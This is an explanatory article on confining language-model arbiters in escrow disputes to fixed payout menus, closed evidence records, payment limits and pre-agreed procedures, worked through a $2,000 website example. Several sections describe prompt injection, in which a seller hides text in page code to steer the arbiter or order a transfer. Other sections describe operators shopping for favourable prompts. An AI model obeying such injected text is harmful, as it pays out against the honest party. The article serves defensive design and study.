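# Restricting language-model arbiters to fixed action menus in automated dispute settlement

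## What an automated arbiter decides and what can be fixed in advance

Automated dispute settlement uses software to decide who receives a payment when a buyer and a seller disagree about whether the seller has earned it. It builds on escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers or someone settles the dispute. The arbiter is the person, jury or model that decides the payout. Several systems announced in 2026 use a large language model as the arbiter. A model can misjudge a case, and a party with money at stake has a reason to mislead it. Designers therefore try to fix, before any dispute begins, which outcomes the arbiter may choose, which documents it may read, and how much money its decisions can move.

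### From deposit to payout

Escrow can work without a blockchain or a language model. On Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, a client with a fixed-price contract can deposit the money in advance. If the client and freelancer have a dispute, Upwork first offers free help in reaching an agreement. If that fails, each side has seven days to accept arbitration and pay toward the fee. If both do, an outside firm issues a binding decision. If both decline arbitration, the deposit goes back to the client, and if only one side pays toward the fee, that side gets the deposit. According to a separate Upwork guide, the process usually takes about 30 days.

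Other systems replace the company holding the deposit with a smart contract, a program on a blockchain (a ledger maintained jointly by many computers). *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for commerce between AI agents, describes such a contract as self-executing code that holds funds and releases them only when predefined conditions are met. The parties then have to trust the code and the network that runs it instead of a company.

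Schwartzbach (2020), in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, describes a dispute of this kind. The buyer pays the price, x, into the contract, and the seller delivers by ordinary means. To contest delivery, the buyer adds a wager, λ. If the seller does not respond, the contract returns both sums to the buyer. If the seller responds, they must stake the same wager. Both parties then submit evidence, and the arbiter names a winner. The winner receives x + λ, the loser receives nothing, and the remaining λ pays for the arbiter's time.

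Whether this arrangement rewards honesty depends on the arbiter's error rate, γ, an upper bound on the chance that it rules against the honest party. Schwartzbach shows that honest conduct is the best strategy for both sides only if the wager lies in this range:

xγ/(1 − γ) < λ < x(1 − γ)/γ

A dishonest seller gains by fighting a justified complaint if the wager is below the lower bound, and an honest seller has too much to lose by answering a false complaint if it is above the upper bound. For a price of $2,000 and an arbiter that errs in 10% of cases, any wager between about $222 and $18,000 works. At a 40% error rate, the range shrinks to roughly $1,333 to $3,000, and at 50% it vanishes. An arbiter's accuracy therefore affects how people behave even in trades that never go to arbitration.

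### Why anyone would use a language model

Code can settle disputes over deadlines more easily than disputes over quality. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for escrow on the Ethereum blockchain, lets anyone trigger a refund to the buyer once the job's expiry date has passed, because the contract only has to compare two times. *RFC*, a 2026 proposal on an Ethereum developers' forum for contracts that carry their own dispute procedure, gives the example of a website that arrives on time but fails its specification in ways that are not obvious. No data feed reports whether a piece of work was good enough. Schwartzbach similarly points out that, for physical goods, no program can rigorously establish that a parcel reached the buyer.

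People can make such judgements, but small claims rarely justify the cost. The American Arbitration Association's *Consumer Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures Administrative Fee Schedule* (2026) sets a filing fee of up to $225 for a consumer who brings a case before one arbitrator. The business pays $375 to file and $1,400 for case management. These fees total up to $2,000, and the arbitrator charges a further $300 an hour. For a dispute between two businesses over less than $75,000, the association's *Commercial Arbitration Fee Schedule 2025* (2025) sets an initial fee of $950 and a further $825 if the case reaches a hearing, again excluding the arbitrator's pay.

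Companies that sell automated arbitration aim to fill this gap. Albert Castellana, who runs the blockchain developer GenLayer Labs, argues in Forbes Croatia's *AI agenti dobivaju vlastiti internetski sud* ("AI agents are getting their own internet court") that hiring a lawyer makes no sense for a $10,000 dispute, and that a ruling by models might cost a few cents. This is a vendor's estimate, and the magazine describes current uses as limited. His firm's technology is used in Internet Court, where several language models jointly decide disputes between AI agents that trade for people or businesses. A group of 27 companies launched it on July 10, 2026, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026).

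Smaller operators have built simpler versions. Abba Baba (2026), which runs escrow for AI agents, reports that it settles clear cases by rule and calls a model, Claude Haiku, only when the parties contest quality or their evidence conflicts. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8183*, a developer describes a test in which three models examined a piece of work; two approved it and one found the evidence insufficient. The agreement score of 0.667 fell below the developer's threshold, so the program rejected the work. Both accounts come from the builders and show that such arbiters run, but they don't establish whether the rulings are good.

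### A $2,000 website

Consider a buyer who locks $2,000 in a smart contract for a website. The written agreement lists five requirements, and the first is that the site follow the buyer's brand guide. The seller delivers on time. The logo and colours are right, but several pages use a different typeface, and the buyer disputes the brand-guide requirement while accepting the other four. The agreement gives the arbiter this action menu, the complete list of outcomes it may choose:

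| Menu entry | Buyer receives | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|
| Release | $0 | $2,000 |
| Refund | $2,000 | $0 |
| Split equally | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Unresolved | $2,000, by the agreed default rule | $0 |

One disputed requirement can decide whether the seller is paid at all. In a sample website contract published with *RFC*, five requirements carry weights of 25, 20, 25, 20 and 10 points, and the seller needs 80 points to be paid. A site that fails only the first requirement scores 75, so the seller receives nothing.

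"Refund" and "unresolved" move the same money here but record different findings. "Refund" means that the site failed the brand-guide requirement. "Unresolved" means that the evidence or the judges did not settle the question, and the parties' own default rule then assigns the money. The difference matters when other systems rely on the record. Abba Baba, for example, adjusts scores on the blockchain along with a refund. A menu that lacks an entry can also force the arbiter to make a ruling it cannot support. Participants in the *ERC-8183* discussion examined a job in which an evaluator (that standard's word for the arbiter) had reported insufficient confidence and paid the seller anyway. Under the standard, it could abstain only by letting the job expire, which could bring a penalty.

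### How an arbiter goes astray

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the case documents as one stream of text, and it can mistake part of a document for an instruction. In prompt injection, someone exploits this weakness by placing text in the model's input to make it follow them instead of its operator. For example, the seller of the website could hide a line in the page's code stating that reviewers must treat the brand-guide requirement as met. The line would be invisible to a person looking at the site but included in the text of a model reading the code.

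The effect of an injected instruction depends on what the model can do. A tool-using agent is a model that chooses its own steps and can call programs, search the web or make payments. In *SoK*, a survey of security in commerce between agents, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels of autonomy in finance, from agents that only advise to agents that manage money without a human approving individual transactions. They trace how an instruction injected at the model level can lead to an unauthorised transfer on a blockchain. They also identify agents that release escrow by judging deliverables as a new point of attack. An arbiter with a fixed menu resembles their "supervised" level, where an agent carries out only pre-approved kinds of transaction within strict limits.

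### Menu, evidence record, payment limit

The action menu limits what the arbiter can order. Suppose the hidden line in the website's code tells the model to send the $2,000 to a third person's account. An arbiter with its own wallet and payment tools might do so, but one confined to the four entries cannot, because the contract has no function that pays a third person. Under *ERC-8183*, once the seller has submitted the work, the evaluator can complete or reject the job, which can otherwise end only by expiring. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes a comparable design in which participants send messages of fixed types and the evaluator's outcome either releases or refunds the service fee. The contract has to enforce the limit, because an injected instruction can compete with a list of outcomes that appears only in the model's prompt.

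The evidence record is the closed set of documents and data that the arbiter may read. It limits the reasons for a choice, which the menu does not. In the website case it might hold the agreement, the brand guide, a dated copy of the site and one statement from each party. The seller then gains nothing by planting favourable reviews on the web or by repairing the typefaces after the complaint. Arbitova's *The arbiter*, a page from a small escrow vendor, describes a model that reads the agreed means of verification, the seller's delivery and the buyer's reason for the dispute. The American Arbitration Association also limits its AI arbitrator tool by type of case, to two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, as Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports. In the website case, a closed record still leaves the seller one way to influence the arbiter, because the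 delivered site belongs in the record and the seller wrote every line of it.

A payment limit, enforced outside the model, caps how much money the arbiter can move in one decision or over a set period. In a single case the escrow balance already sets a cap, because the contract cannot pay out more than the $2,000 it holds. A separate limit becomes useful when one arbiter serves many contracts. If 200 such websites were in dispute on the same day, and their sellers all used a hidden phrase that made the model choose "release", the menu would allow every order, and together the orders would move $400,000. A daily limit of $20,000 would stop the payouts after ten and give someone time to notice, though it would also delay payments to honest sellers.

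Existing designs apply such ceilings to agents that spend money, and the same method can limit what an arbiter moves out of its escrow accounts. In the *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), the buyer's agent keeps its funds in a wallet whose contract enforces a spending limit. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) goes further and requires the agent to attach to each action a proof that the action complies with the agreed clauses. A program outside the model checks each proof, and no action runs without a valid one, so the clauses hold even when text the agent has read has taken control of it.

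### Wrong choice, forbidden act, faulty execution

An arbiter can still pick the wrong entry on the menu. It might order a refund when the site did follow the brand guide, and the seller would lose $2,000 even though every restriction held. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, by Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean, gives a sense of how often such errors might occur. All three hold posts at the dispute-resolution company Kleros. They gave two models the same 99 customer claims against a cryptocurrency exchange, with the same instructions and a choice between consumer and company. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the consumer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. At least 11 claims therefore received opposite rulings, and if each claim has a right answer, one model was wrong in each of those. The human jurors' results were closer to Claude's, but a jury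 can also be wrong, and the claims all involved one company. An arbiter acting in bad faith can also make wrong rulings. CryptoSlate notes that the security section of *ERC-8183* warns of malicious evaluators who approve or reject jobs arbitrarily.

An arbiter can also fail by acting outside the menu, such as by paying a stranger, emptying another customer's escrow or changing the terms of the contract. These actions require some power beyond choosing an entry, so a contract that accepts only the listed outcomes prevents them as long as its code is sound and the arbiter holds no other keys.

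A correct ruling can still lead to the wrong payment, and a more accurate model would not prevent this. One contributor to the *RFC* discussion insists on distinguishing what the judge returned, what the contract was authorised to do and what actually happened. At Abba Baba, the platform's AI service submits each outcome to the contract from an authorised address. If that software confused two codes, it could turn a finding for the seller into a refund. Under *ERC-8183*, the buyer may attach a program, called a hook, that runs before and after most steps. A faulty or malicious hook can block the evaluator's order to pay the seller until the job expires. Anyone can then trigger a refund, and the buyer recovers the money although the evaluator found for the seller. *ERC-8183* exempts refunds from hooks so that no hook can trap the money forever, but this leaves the seller at risk of not being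 paid.

### Four views on how much to fix

Proponents of a fixed menu hold that a short list of outcomes, enforced by the contract, provides most of the protection, and that the arbiter's method can vary from job to job. *ERC-8183* takes this approach and leaves open how an evaluator reaches its decision. Others want to fix the evidence and the whole procedure too. In their view, if two parties agree on the outcomes but not on the model, the prompt or the vote-counting rule, they leave the real decision to whoever sets those later. *RFC* proposes writing all of this into a document that both parties accept along with the contract.

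A third camp objects that a closed record can leave out relevant facts. If the brand guide changed halfway through the job and neither party submitted the new version, an arbiter allowed to look for it will rule better than one limited to the record. The remaining view is that people should make the final decision, with models sorting cases or drafting proposals. Arbitova already combines model and human decisions by sending a case to a human reviewer when the model's stated confidence is below 0.85. EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Jeremy Allaire, the head of the payments company Circle, outlined a planned system that would combine AI jurors with human arbitrators.

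Much of the disagreement is about facts. If a menu and a payment limit keep the largest possible loss small, occasional wrong rulings may be acceptable in exchange for speed. That argument weakens if a party can reliably steer the model toward the entry it wants, because the errors then become frequent and all favour that party. The "unresolved" entry protects people only if models choose it when the evidence is weak. The case for letting an arbiter search for its own evidence depends on whether the mistakes this prevents outweigh those that unrestricted tools introduce.

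## The case for a fixed menu enforced by the contract

Proponents of a fixed menu assume that the model will sometimes misjudge a case and that someone will eventually gain control of it. Better training and prompts make both less likely, but nobody has shown that they rule either out. Proponents therefore focus on the program that holds the money. If that program can carry out only the outcomes the parties listed, a mistaken or compromised arbiter can do no more than pick one of them. The parties can check this protection before they sign by reading the contract's code. It applies whether the model is weak or strong, and even if the model is replaced halfway through the job.

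### A model that only selects

Security researchers have reached a similar design for AI agents in general. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. They propose six patterns for building narrower agents. In the simplest, the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one or more predefined actions, other software carries them out, and the results never return to the model. One example is a shop's chatbot that can only fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the settings page for passwords or payment details.

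Withholding results from the model matters because a result, such as the text of a file, can contain an injected instruction. For an assistant that manages files on a computer, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the action-selector design "trivially immune" to prompt injection, since the model never reads the files. They acknowledge that someone has to write every command in advance and that the assistant loses most of its ability to search by meaning, a large part of the reason for using a model. In their customer-service case, the system blocks a reasonable request that its developers did not foresee. They also concede that a malicious prompt can influence which listed request the system selects, so the design relies on every listed request being safe to run.

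An arbiter can adopt only part of this pattern. It doesn't need to see what happens after its ruling, but it has to read what the parties wrote, because the website, the agreement and the complaint make up the case. And "release", unlike fetching a link, does harm whenever the seller has failed to deliver. The pattern therefore protects the list of actions, but the parties' text can still manipulate which one the arbiter chooses.

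The same paper's map-reduce pattern is a closer match. An isolated model reads each document and returns only a limited answer, such as yes or no, and a separate step acts on the collected answers. In the paper's example, an assistant looks for invoices and emails them to the accounts department. At worst, a malicious file is marked as an invoice, which the attacker could have achieved by supplying a real one. Escrow is different because a seller who obtains "requirement met" through a hidden line in the page saves the cost of meeting the requirement.

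### Where the limit can sit

Designers can enforce the menu while the model writes its answer, after it has finished, or in the contract. The $2,000 website dispute can illustrate all three. Its menu entries are 0 for unresolved, 1 for release, 2 for refund and 3 for an equal split, and the hidden line again tells the model to order a transfer to a third person.

Constrained decoding acts while the model writes. A language model produces text in small units called tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the decoding software picks one. Constrained decoding masks every token that could not lead to a permitted answer, which means setting its probability to zero, and rescales the others so that they add up to one. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and A is the set of permitted tokens, each token in A receives the new probability

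p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), with the sum taken over every token u in A.

For answers longer than one token, Willard and Louf's *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) shows how to work out in advance which tokens the format allows at each point.

Suppose the hidden line takes effect and the model gives 90% probability to tokens that would begin the transfer order. It gives 6% to "1" (release), 3% to "2" (refund), and 0.5% each to "3" and "0". The mask removes the transfer order, and rescaling raises release to 60% and refund to 30%. The answer is certain to be on the menu, but the ruling the contract receives gives no sign that, without the mask, the model would have begun the transfer order nine times out of ten.

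A parser, by contrast, is a program that checks the finished answer. The model writes freely, and a strict parser accepts the reply only if it is one of the four numbers and nothing else. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest such checks, for example a text pattern that admits only a number. A looser parser that searched for the word "release" would also find it in "the evidence does not justify release". In the website case, the strict parser rejects the transfer order and can log the failure, which gives the operator a reason to inspect the page.

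The designer still has to decide what follows a rejected answer. If the program keeps querying the model until it gets a valid number, the result will be "release" 60% of the time and "refund" 30%, the same as with the mask, but more slowly. Treating the first rejected answer as "unresolved" avoids this, but it gives a party who prefers the default rule a reason to cause a rejection.

The mask and the parser run on computers that the arbiter's operator, or the company hosting the model, controls. An intruder who takes over those computers can disable the mask and the parser, or ignore the model and write the answer by hand. The contract's code runs on the many computers that maintain the blockchain, which the intruder does not control. The contract checks that each message comes from the arbiter's address, that the dispute is open, and that the number lies between 0 and 3. It then looks up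 the payout in its own code. The transfer order fails because the message has no field for naming an account.

The intruder can still send "1", and the seller will then receive the $2,000. An outsider who steals the arbiter's signing key has the same power, but cannot pay themselves from someone else's escrow. To profit, they would have to work with one of the parties or sell rulings to them. The earlier checks are still worthwhile because they catch ordinary faults before anything reaches the blockchain, but only the contract's check holds if the host is compromised.

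### Two standard interfaces

Kleros' *ERC-792* describes an Ethereum standard in which an arbitrator contract gives rulings and an arbitrable contract, which can be an escrow, enforces them. To open a dispute, the escrow contract calls `createDispute`, pays the arbitration fee and states how many choices the arbitrator will have. The arbitrator later calls the function `rule` with two numbers, one identifying the dispute and the other giving the ruling. A ruling of zero means the arbitrator is unable or unwilling to decide. The interface also provides for appeals. The standard doesn't specify how the arbitrator works, so a jury, a single person or a language model could make the rulings, and developers could replace one with another without rewriting the escrow.

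Kleros' *Implementing an Arbitrable* includes a teaching example of a contract that enforces a fixed menu, with a warning against production use. The contract's rule function rejects a call unless the caller is the named arbitrator, a dispute is open and the ruling is no higher than 2. Ruling 1 sends the whole balance to the payer, and ruling 2 sends it to the payee. Ruling 0 passes the same checks but has no payout, so the contract marks the case as resolved without paying anyone. None of its other functions can then release the money. A menu that lets the arbiter refuse to rule therefore needs a payout for that option, such as the default rule in the website agreement.

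The arbiter also needs to know what each ruling number means. A companion standard, ERC-1497, in Kleros's *erc-792* repository, sets out how a contract publishes the agreement, the question in dispute and the title of each ruling option, and how parties submit evidence. These titles are usually in a file outside the contract. If the file labels option 1 "refund" but the code pays the seller on ruling 1, an arbiter that correctly decides for the buyer will send the money to the seller. Both sides therefore need to compare the labels with the code before they deposit anything.

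The menu in ERC-8183 is shorter, because the evaluator can only complete or reject the job. Under the draft by Crapis and colleagues, the buyer names the evaluator when creating the job. The evaluator can be a third party, the buyer or another smart contract. A developer could use such a contract to connect an ERC-792 arbitrator, translating ruling 1 into "reject" and ruling 2 into "complete". Ruling 0 would have no counterpart, so the connecting contract could only let the job expire. The standard has no appeal, so a rejection is final. Mao and colleagues describe the standard's deployment in early 2026 as limited, so there is little experience of how the two-way choice works in practice.

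The sample code that accompanies the standard also lets an administrator replace the contract's program, including the list of outcomes. Anyone relying on a fixed menu therefore needs to know who can change it. The administrator can also change the platform's fee and the evaluator's fee at any time, up to a combined 100% of the price, and the contract applies whatever rates are in force when the evaluator approves the work. A seller who accepted a job at a 1% fee could deliver a perfect website and receive nothing. The evaluator's fee is payable only on approval, so a paid evaluator has a reason to approve. In the forum discussion of the draft by Crapis and colleagues, one participant supported charging on rejection as well, to remove this incentive.

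A system on Solana, another blockchain, separates ruling from payment in the same way. In *Accord*, Schuh (2026) gives the example of a dispute between a client and a developer over 2,000 USDC, a digital token intended to be worth a dollar. The escrow program files the case with two options, release and refund, and Accord stores them so that nobody can alter them. Three human jurors vote, the ruling is "refund", and the escrow program reads it and pays the client. The process takes about four days and costs the filer 15 USDC plus transaction fees. Accord never holds the disputed money, so it cannot compel payment, and Schuh lists an application ignoring the ruling as a remaining risk.

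### A theorem about how a contract ends

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* supports the same idea with a mathematical result. The system's proof-checking program is called the Airlock. Under its control, a contract in the system's standard form ends in at most one of these ways:

- Void: the conditions for starting did not hold, and the agent never acted.
- Settled: the agreed settlement procedure ran, starting from a state in which the contract's goal held.
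- Terminated: the agreed termination procedure, such as a refund, ran after the system found a condition for ending the contract.

The proof tracks a status label that only the settlement routine and the Airlock's own control routine can change. Once the label shows that the contract has ended, the Airlock runs nothing further, so a contract cannot settle in the seller's favour and later terminate with a refund to the buyer. A guarantee of at most one outcome would still allow a contract that never ends, so another theorem shows that if a contract with a deadline starts, settlement or termination begins by that date. The theorem does not show that the payment arrives, because an outside payment service can still fail.

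The first theorem depends on four assumptions. The proof checker must accept only valid proofs. The formal descriptions of the agent's tools must cover everything those tools can do. The control routine must start the contract in a state that complies with its clauses and keep it compliant while the routine runs. The Airlock must run as specified, so that, for instance, nobody can change a payment after its proof has passed. None of these assumptions concerns the agent's honesty or skill. For the result to hold in the outside world as well as in the system's records, the records must also match events, the clauses must express what the parties wanted, and the agent must have no way to act except through the Airlock.

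For questions that no formula can settle, the parties appoint an "expert", which may be a fixed model with a fixed prompt. Its recorded verdict counts as the truth. In the website case, the goal could be that the site meets all five requirements, with the expert deciding whether it follows the brand guide. If the hidden line misleads the expert, the seller's agent can construct a valid proof from a false verdict, and the Airlock will pay. The theorem guarantees an agreed ending reached by an agreed route, as does a menu in a smart contract. But a smart contract governs only what happens on a blockchain, while the Airlock can also control hotel bookings or the release of documents.

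### Human arbiters with short menus

Courts and arbitrators have long worked under similar restrictions. In classical Rome, a magistrate called the praetor approved a written formula for a lawsuit, and a private citizen then judged the case under it. The jurist Gaius records one in the fourth book of his *Institutes*, from the second century AD. If it appeared that the defendant owed the plaintiff 10,000 sesterces, the judge was to order him to pay that amount, and otherwise to absolve him. A judge who awarded a different sum became personally liable. When the claim had no definite amount, the formula could set a maximum.

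This arrangement let laymen decide cases while the magistrate kept control of the law, but it could be harsh. According to Gaius, a plaintiff who claimed more than was due lost the whole claim, and a judgment was always for money, even if the plaintiff wanted a particular object back. A judge could refuse to decide a case. Aulus Gellius, in *Attic Nights*, recalls one in which a man of good character claimed a debt, without documents or witnesses, from a man of bad character. Gellius swore that the matter was not clear to him and was released from judging it.

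In modern domain-name disputes, the arbiter also has no direct control over the property. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, adopted its *Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy* in 1999. A trademark owner who challenges a registration can ask a private panel only to cancel the name or transfer it. If the panel agrees, the company that manages the registration (the registrar) carries out the decision after ten business days unless the holder has gone to court. With so little to decide, panels can usually work from documents alone and finish quickly. But the trademark owner cannot win compensation for lost sales in that proceeding, and a wrongly accused holder receives no damages either.

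Doubts about the panels' impartiality persisted despite the short menu. Michael Geist's *Fair.com?* (2001) found that complainants won about 83% of cases before a single panelist and 60% before panels of three. The dispute service selects single panelists, while the parties have more influence over who sits on a panel of three. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because the cases in the two groups may also have differed in strength.

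In final-offer arbitration, the parties write the menu themselves: each submits a figure, and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. Carl Stevens proposed the method for labour disputes in 1966. An arbitrator free to choose any figure may split the difference, which rewards extreme demands, and Stevens expected the risk of losing outright to push the parties towards agreement. Henry Farber's *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration* (1980) assumes that the arbitrator picks whichever offer is closer to the award they consider fair. If the website's buyer offers $1,200 and the seller asks for $1,900, the midpoint is $1,550, so an arbitrator who thinks $1,600 is fair would award $1,900.

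Farber showed that the two sides' offers in final-offer arbitration need not converge, because each side weighs a better figure against a smaller chance of winning. In a 1992 experiment, Ashenfelter, Currie, Farber and Spiegel found that final-offer arbitration produced at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration. Restricting the arbitrator to the two offers prevents compromise awards, but the experiment does not support the hope that it also makes parties settle.

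High-low agreements leave the arbiter free and restrict the payment. Before a verdict, the parties to a lawsuit agree on a floor, L, and a ceiling, H. If the verdict is v, the defendant pays

min(H, max(L, v)).

Prescott, Spier and Yoon studied these agreements in *Trial and Settlement* (2014), using claims data from a national insurance company. In their account, the agreements appeal to parties who each expect to do well at trial but want protection from an extreme award. In exchange, a plaintiff whose claim is worth more than the ceiling gives up the excess. In the website dispute, a floor of $500 and a ceiling of $1,500 for the seller would halve the amount that depends on the ruling, from $2,000 to $1,000, but a seller who had done everything right would lose $500 even after winning.

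### When no listed outcome is fair

Critics of short menus object that every option may be unjust. In the website case, a sensible human mediator would probably require the seller to correct the typefaces before the money is released. If the menu offers only release and refund, either the seller collects the full price for unfinished work or the buyer gets a usable website for nothing. A more accurate arbiter would not help, because it would still have to choose one of these results, and the contract would enforce it.

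Participants in the forum discussion of ERC-8183, the draft by Crapis and colleagues, debated a version of this problem after the job in which an evaluator approved payment despite insufficient confidence. The evaluator's record shows a score of 58 and a grade of D, with low confidence because the wallet it assessed had no transaction history. One participant asked whether evaluators needed a way to abstain. A representative of the evaluation service argued against it, saying that an approval with a warning gives other users more information than an abstention, and that an easy exit would remove the pressure to improve. They added that reassigned cases might pass from one abstaining evaluator to the next, and that software around the evaluator could handle doubtful cases. The participant who had asked the question agreed.

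The first of these arguments is weak when a payment depends on the answer. The seller keeps the money regardless of the warning, and the arbiter could give the same explanation when it abstains. Repeated abstention is a more serious concern, but a default rule prevents it because the first "unresolved" ends the case. The reserved zero in Kleros' interface shows that adding an "unresolved" option to the menu takes little code. Surrounding software is a poor substitute for that option under ERC-8183, because withholding a decision only leads to the refund on expiry.

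Defenders of fixed menus reply that a fixed menu can still allow finely graded outcomes. Another contributor to the discussion of the draft by Crapis and colleagues, while promoting a separate project, proposed paying for work in stages. With the sample contract's weights, the $2,000 website job would become five jobs worth $500, $400, $500, $400 and $200. An evaluator that finds only the brand-guide requirement unmet would refund $500 and release $1,500. Five rulings with two options each allow 32 combinations. However, the method suits only work whose parts have value on their own, and a shop site without a working checkout may be worthless even if its colours are good.

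A contract can also accept a percentage. Schuh lets a pool of jurors rule by number and takes the median of their votes. If three jurors would give the seller 80%, 75% and nothing, the seller receives 75%, so the vote for nothing has little effect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly let an action selector fill a blank in a predefined command. The escrow contract would check that the number lies between 0 and 100, and it could still pay only the buyer and the seller.

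A redelivery entry on the menu would come closest to the mediator's answer. It could give the seller seven days to correct the typefaces while the $2,000 stays in escrow. The contract should allow redelivery only once, or the case could go back and forth indefinitely. ERC-8183 cannot support redelivery within a single job, because none of its permitted changes returns submitted work to the seller.

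Every entry added to the menu means more code to test and more for the parties to argue about. An option to split may lead an uncertain arbiter to compromise, which final-offer arbitration was meant to prevent. An option to decline to rule helps whichever party the default favors. Under the website agreement that is the buyer, who therefore gains if the evidence stays confused.

A payout menu cannot provide some remedies. If the wrong typefaces forced the buyer to postpone a product launch at a cost of $10,000, an escrow holding $2,000 could not cover the loss. The contract also could not make the seller hand over a password or stop using the buyer's logo elsewhere. The domain-name policy leaves such claims to the courts, and an escrow agreement can do the same by stating that the ruling decides only who gets the deposit.

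## The case for fixing the evidence and the procedure as well

A contract that permits four outcomes still leaves open how the arbiter picks one. In the website dispute, someone has to write the model's prompt, decide whether the model sees the page's code or a picture of it, and choose how many times to run it and how to count the results. An arbiter's operator who makes those choices after the dispute begins can privately try several combinations and use whichever favours the seller. Supporters of a fixed procedure therefore want the buyer and the seller to agree on the method when they agree on the price.

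### How far a change of wording moves a verdict

Experimental evidence supports the concern about prompts. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) at the freelance marketplace Upwork gave five models an original judging prompt and four rewordings of it. One prompt asked whether a chatbot's response was understandable, and another whether it was clear and easy to comprehend. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.89 across five repeats of the same prompt and 0.80 for ten people working from the reworded instructions. Across rewordings, the models averaged 0.40. Their agreement was highest (0.69) when they checked an answer against supplied evidence and lowest (0.26) when they judged the overall quality of a conversation. Comparing a page with a brand guide resembles the evidence check, so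 agreement would probably be closer to the higher figure.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, found a more modest effect. They put each of 880 items to a model four times, twice in each of two wordings, to separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs. Across 25 models, rewording reduced agreement on all four kinds of task, but by a practically meaningful margin on only two. Agreement fell most on ratings from one to five, which favours asking an arbiter for a pass or fail, but Subasic and colleagues found no such advantage for yes-or-no questions after correcting for chance.

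Even the order of the text can affect verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), moving a policy's exceptions to the front without changing their content flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the usual variation. The equivalent in escrow would be rearranging the clauses of the website agreement.

These experiments measure accidental differences, but an operator with a motive can search for a useful one. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examines the same opportunity in research that uses models to label text. In 94.4% of cases where two groups did not really differ, at least one of the tested combinations of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Committing to every combination in advance makes such a search harder, because the researcher can no longer choose after seeing the results.

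Searching works because an operator needs only one prompt to produce the wrong answer. Suppose the buyer deserves to win, and each of 20 equivalent prompts has a 10% chance of wrongly producing "release". An operator limited to one prompt gets "release" 10% of the time. If the prompts err independently, an operator who can try all 20 gets it at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. In practice, prompts given to the same model tend to fail on the same cases, so the figure would be lower.

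Newer models may also be less sensitive to changes in the prompt. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), a study of models interpreting legal language, cites work in which GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to such changes, although its answers still matched human judgement poorly. If that robustness carries over to escrow, fixing the prompt's exact wording will matter less. The choice of evidence and the arithmetic that turns several answers into one payout would still need to be fixed in advance.

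### Agreeing on the method before anyone has a side

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, face a similar problem when a contract's wording is ambiguous. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall proposes recording the exact model version, the prompt and the permitted sources on a blockchain when a market opens. Traders who dislike the arrangement can stay out. Hall, who also advises blockchain companies, accepts that the model will make mistakes but argues that it only has to be predictable, since traders can allow for its known tendencies in the price. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* replies that the idea works only if others can reproduce the decisions.

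Hall's pricing argument applies only partly to escrow. A trader can bet on either side of a question, but a web designer is always the seller and can respond to an unfavourable judge only by charging more or declining the job.

Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, published by a company that develops AI for blockchains, gives a mathematical version of the argument. A model answers first, and token holders can then overturn the answer by vote. Let ε be the chance that the model is wrong and α the share of votes needed to overturn it. Someone who wants a false outcome needs a share of α to overturn a correct answer, but only about 1 − α to protect a wrong one. Gensyn scores the system's vulnerability as

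δ = max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), εα}.

If the model and prompt are final before anyone takes a position, the model's error rate ε does not depend on who has money at stake. The designer can then set α, the majority needed to overturn an answer, to 1 − ε, which reduces δ to ε(1 − ε). With a 5% error rate, α is 95% and δ is 0.0475. If someone with a stake can shape the model's answer, ε could be anything from 0 to 1. The best available α is then one half, and δ rises to 0.5.

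The result holds only if the parties cannot influence the answer. In escrow, a fixed prompt does not guarantee this, because the seller's own page is still part of the evidence.

### What a procedure manifest contains

The most detailed design for escrow is the forum proposal *RFC*, which fixes the procedure in a document called a procedure manifest. The proposal is meant to fill a gap left by Crapis and colleagues, who allowed an evaluator to decide by any method. It is still a draft under public review, with a specification, sample contracts and checking software, but no deployed arbitration service.

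The table combines the figures in the proposal's sample contract with the details of the $2,000 website.

| Item in the manifest | Website example | Risk if the parties leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Five, weighted 25, 20, 25, 20 and 10; payment at 80 points | Someone reweights them after delivery |
| Judge models | Three, each with a stated version | The operator picks a lenient model |
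| Prompts | Exact text, asking for PASS or FAIL | The operator searches for a helpful wording |
| Number of runs | Five per judge | The operator stops when ahead |
| Counting rules | How five runs make one vote, and three votes one finding | Two programs derive different payouts |
| Admissible evidence | Agreement, brand guide, dated copy of the site, one statement from each party | A party adds or removes documents |
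| Transformations | The program that converts the site for the model | The conversion hides the disputed feature |
| Burden of proof | The seller must show that the site meets each requirement | Each side expects the other to prove its case |
| Default rule | An unresolved requirement counts against the seller | The operator decides doubtful cases |
| Remedy | Release or refund of the $2,000 | The finding does not determine the payment |

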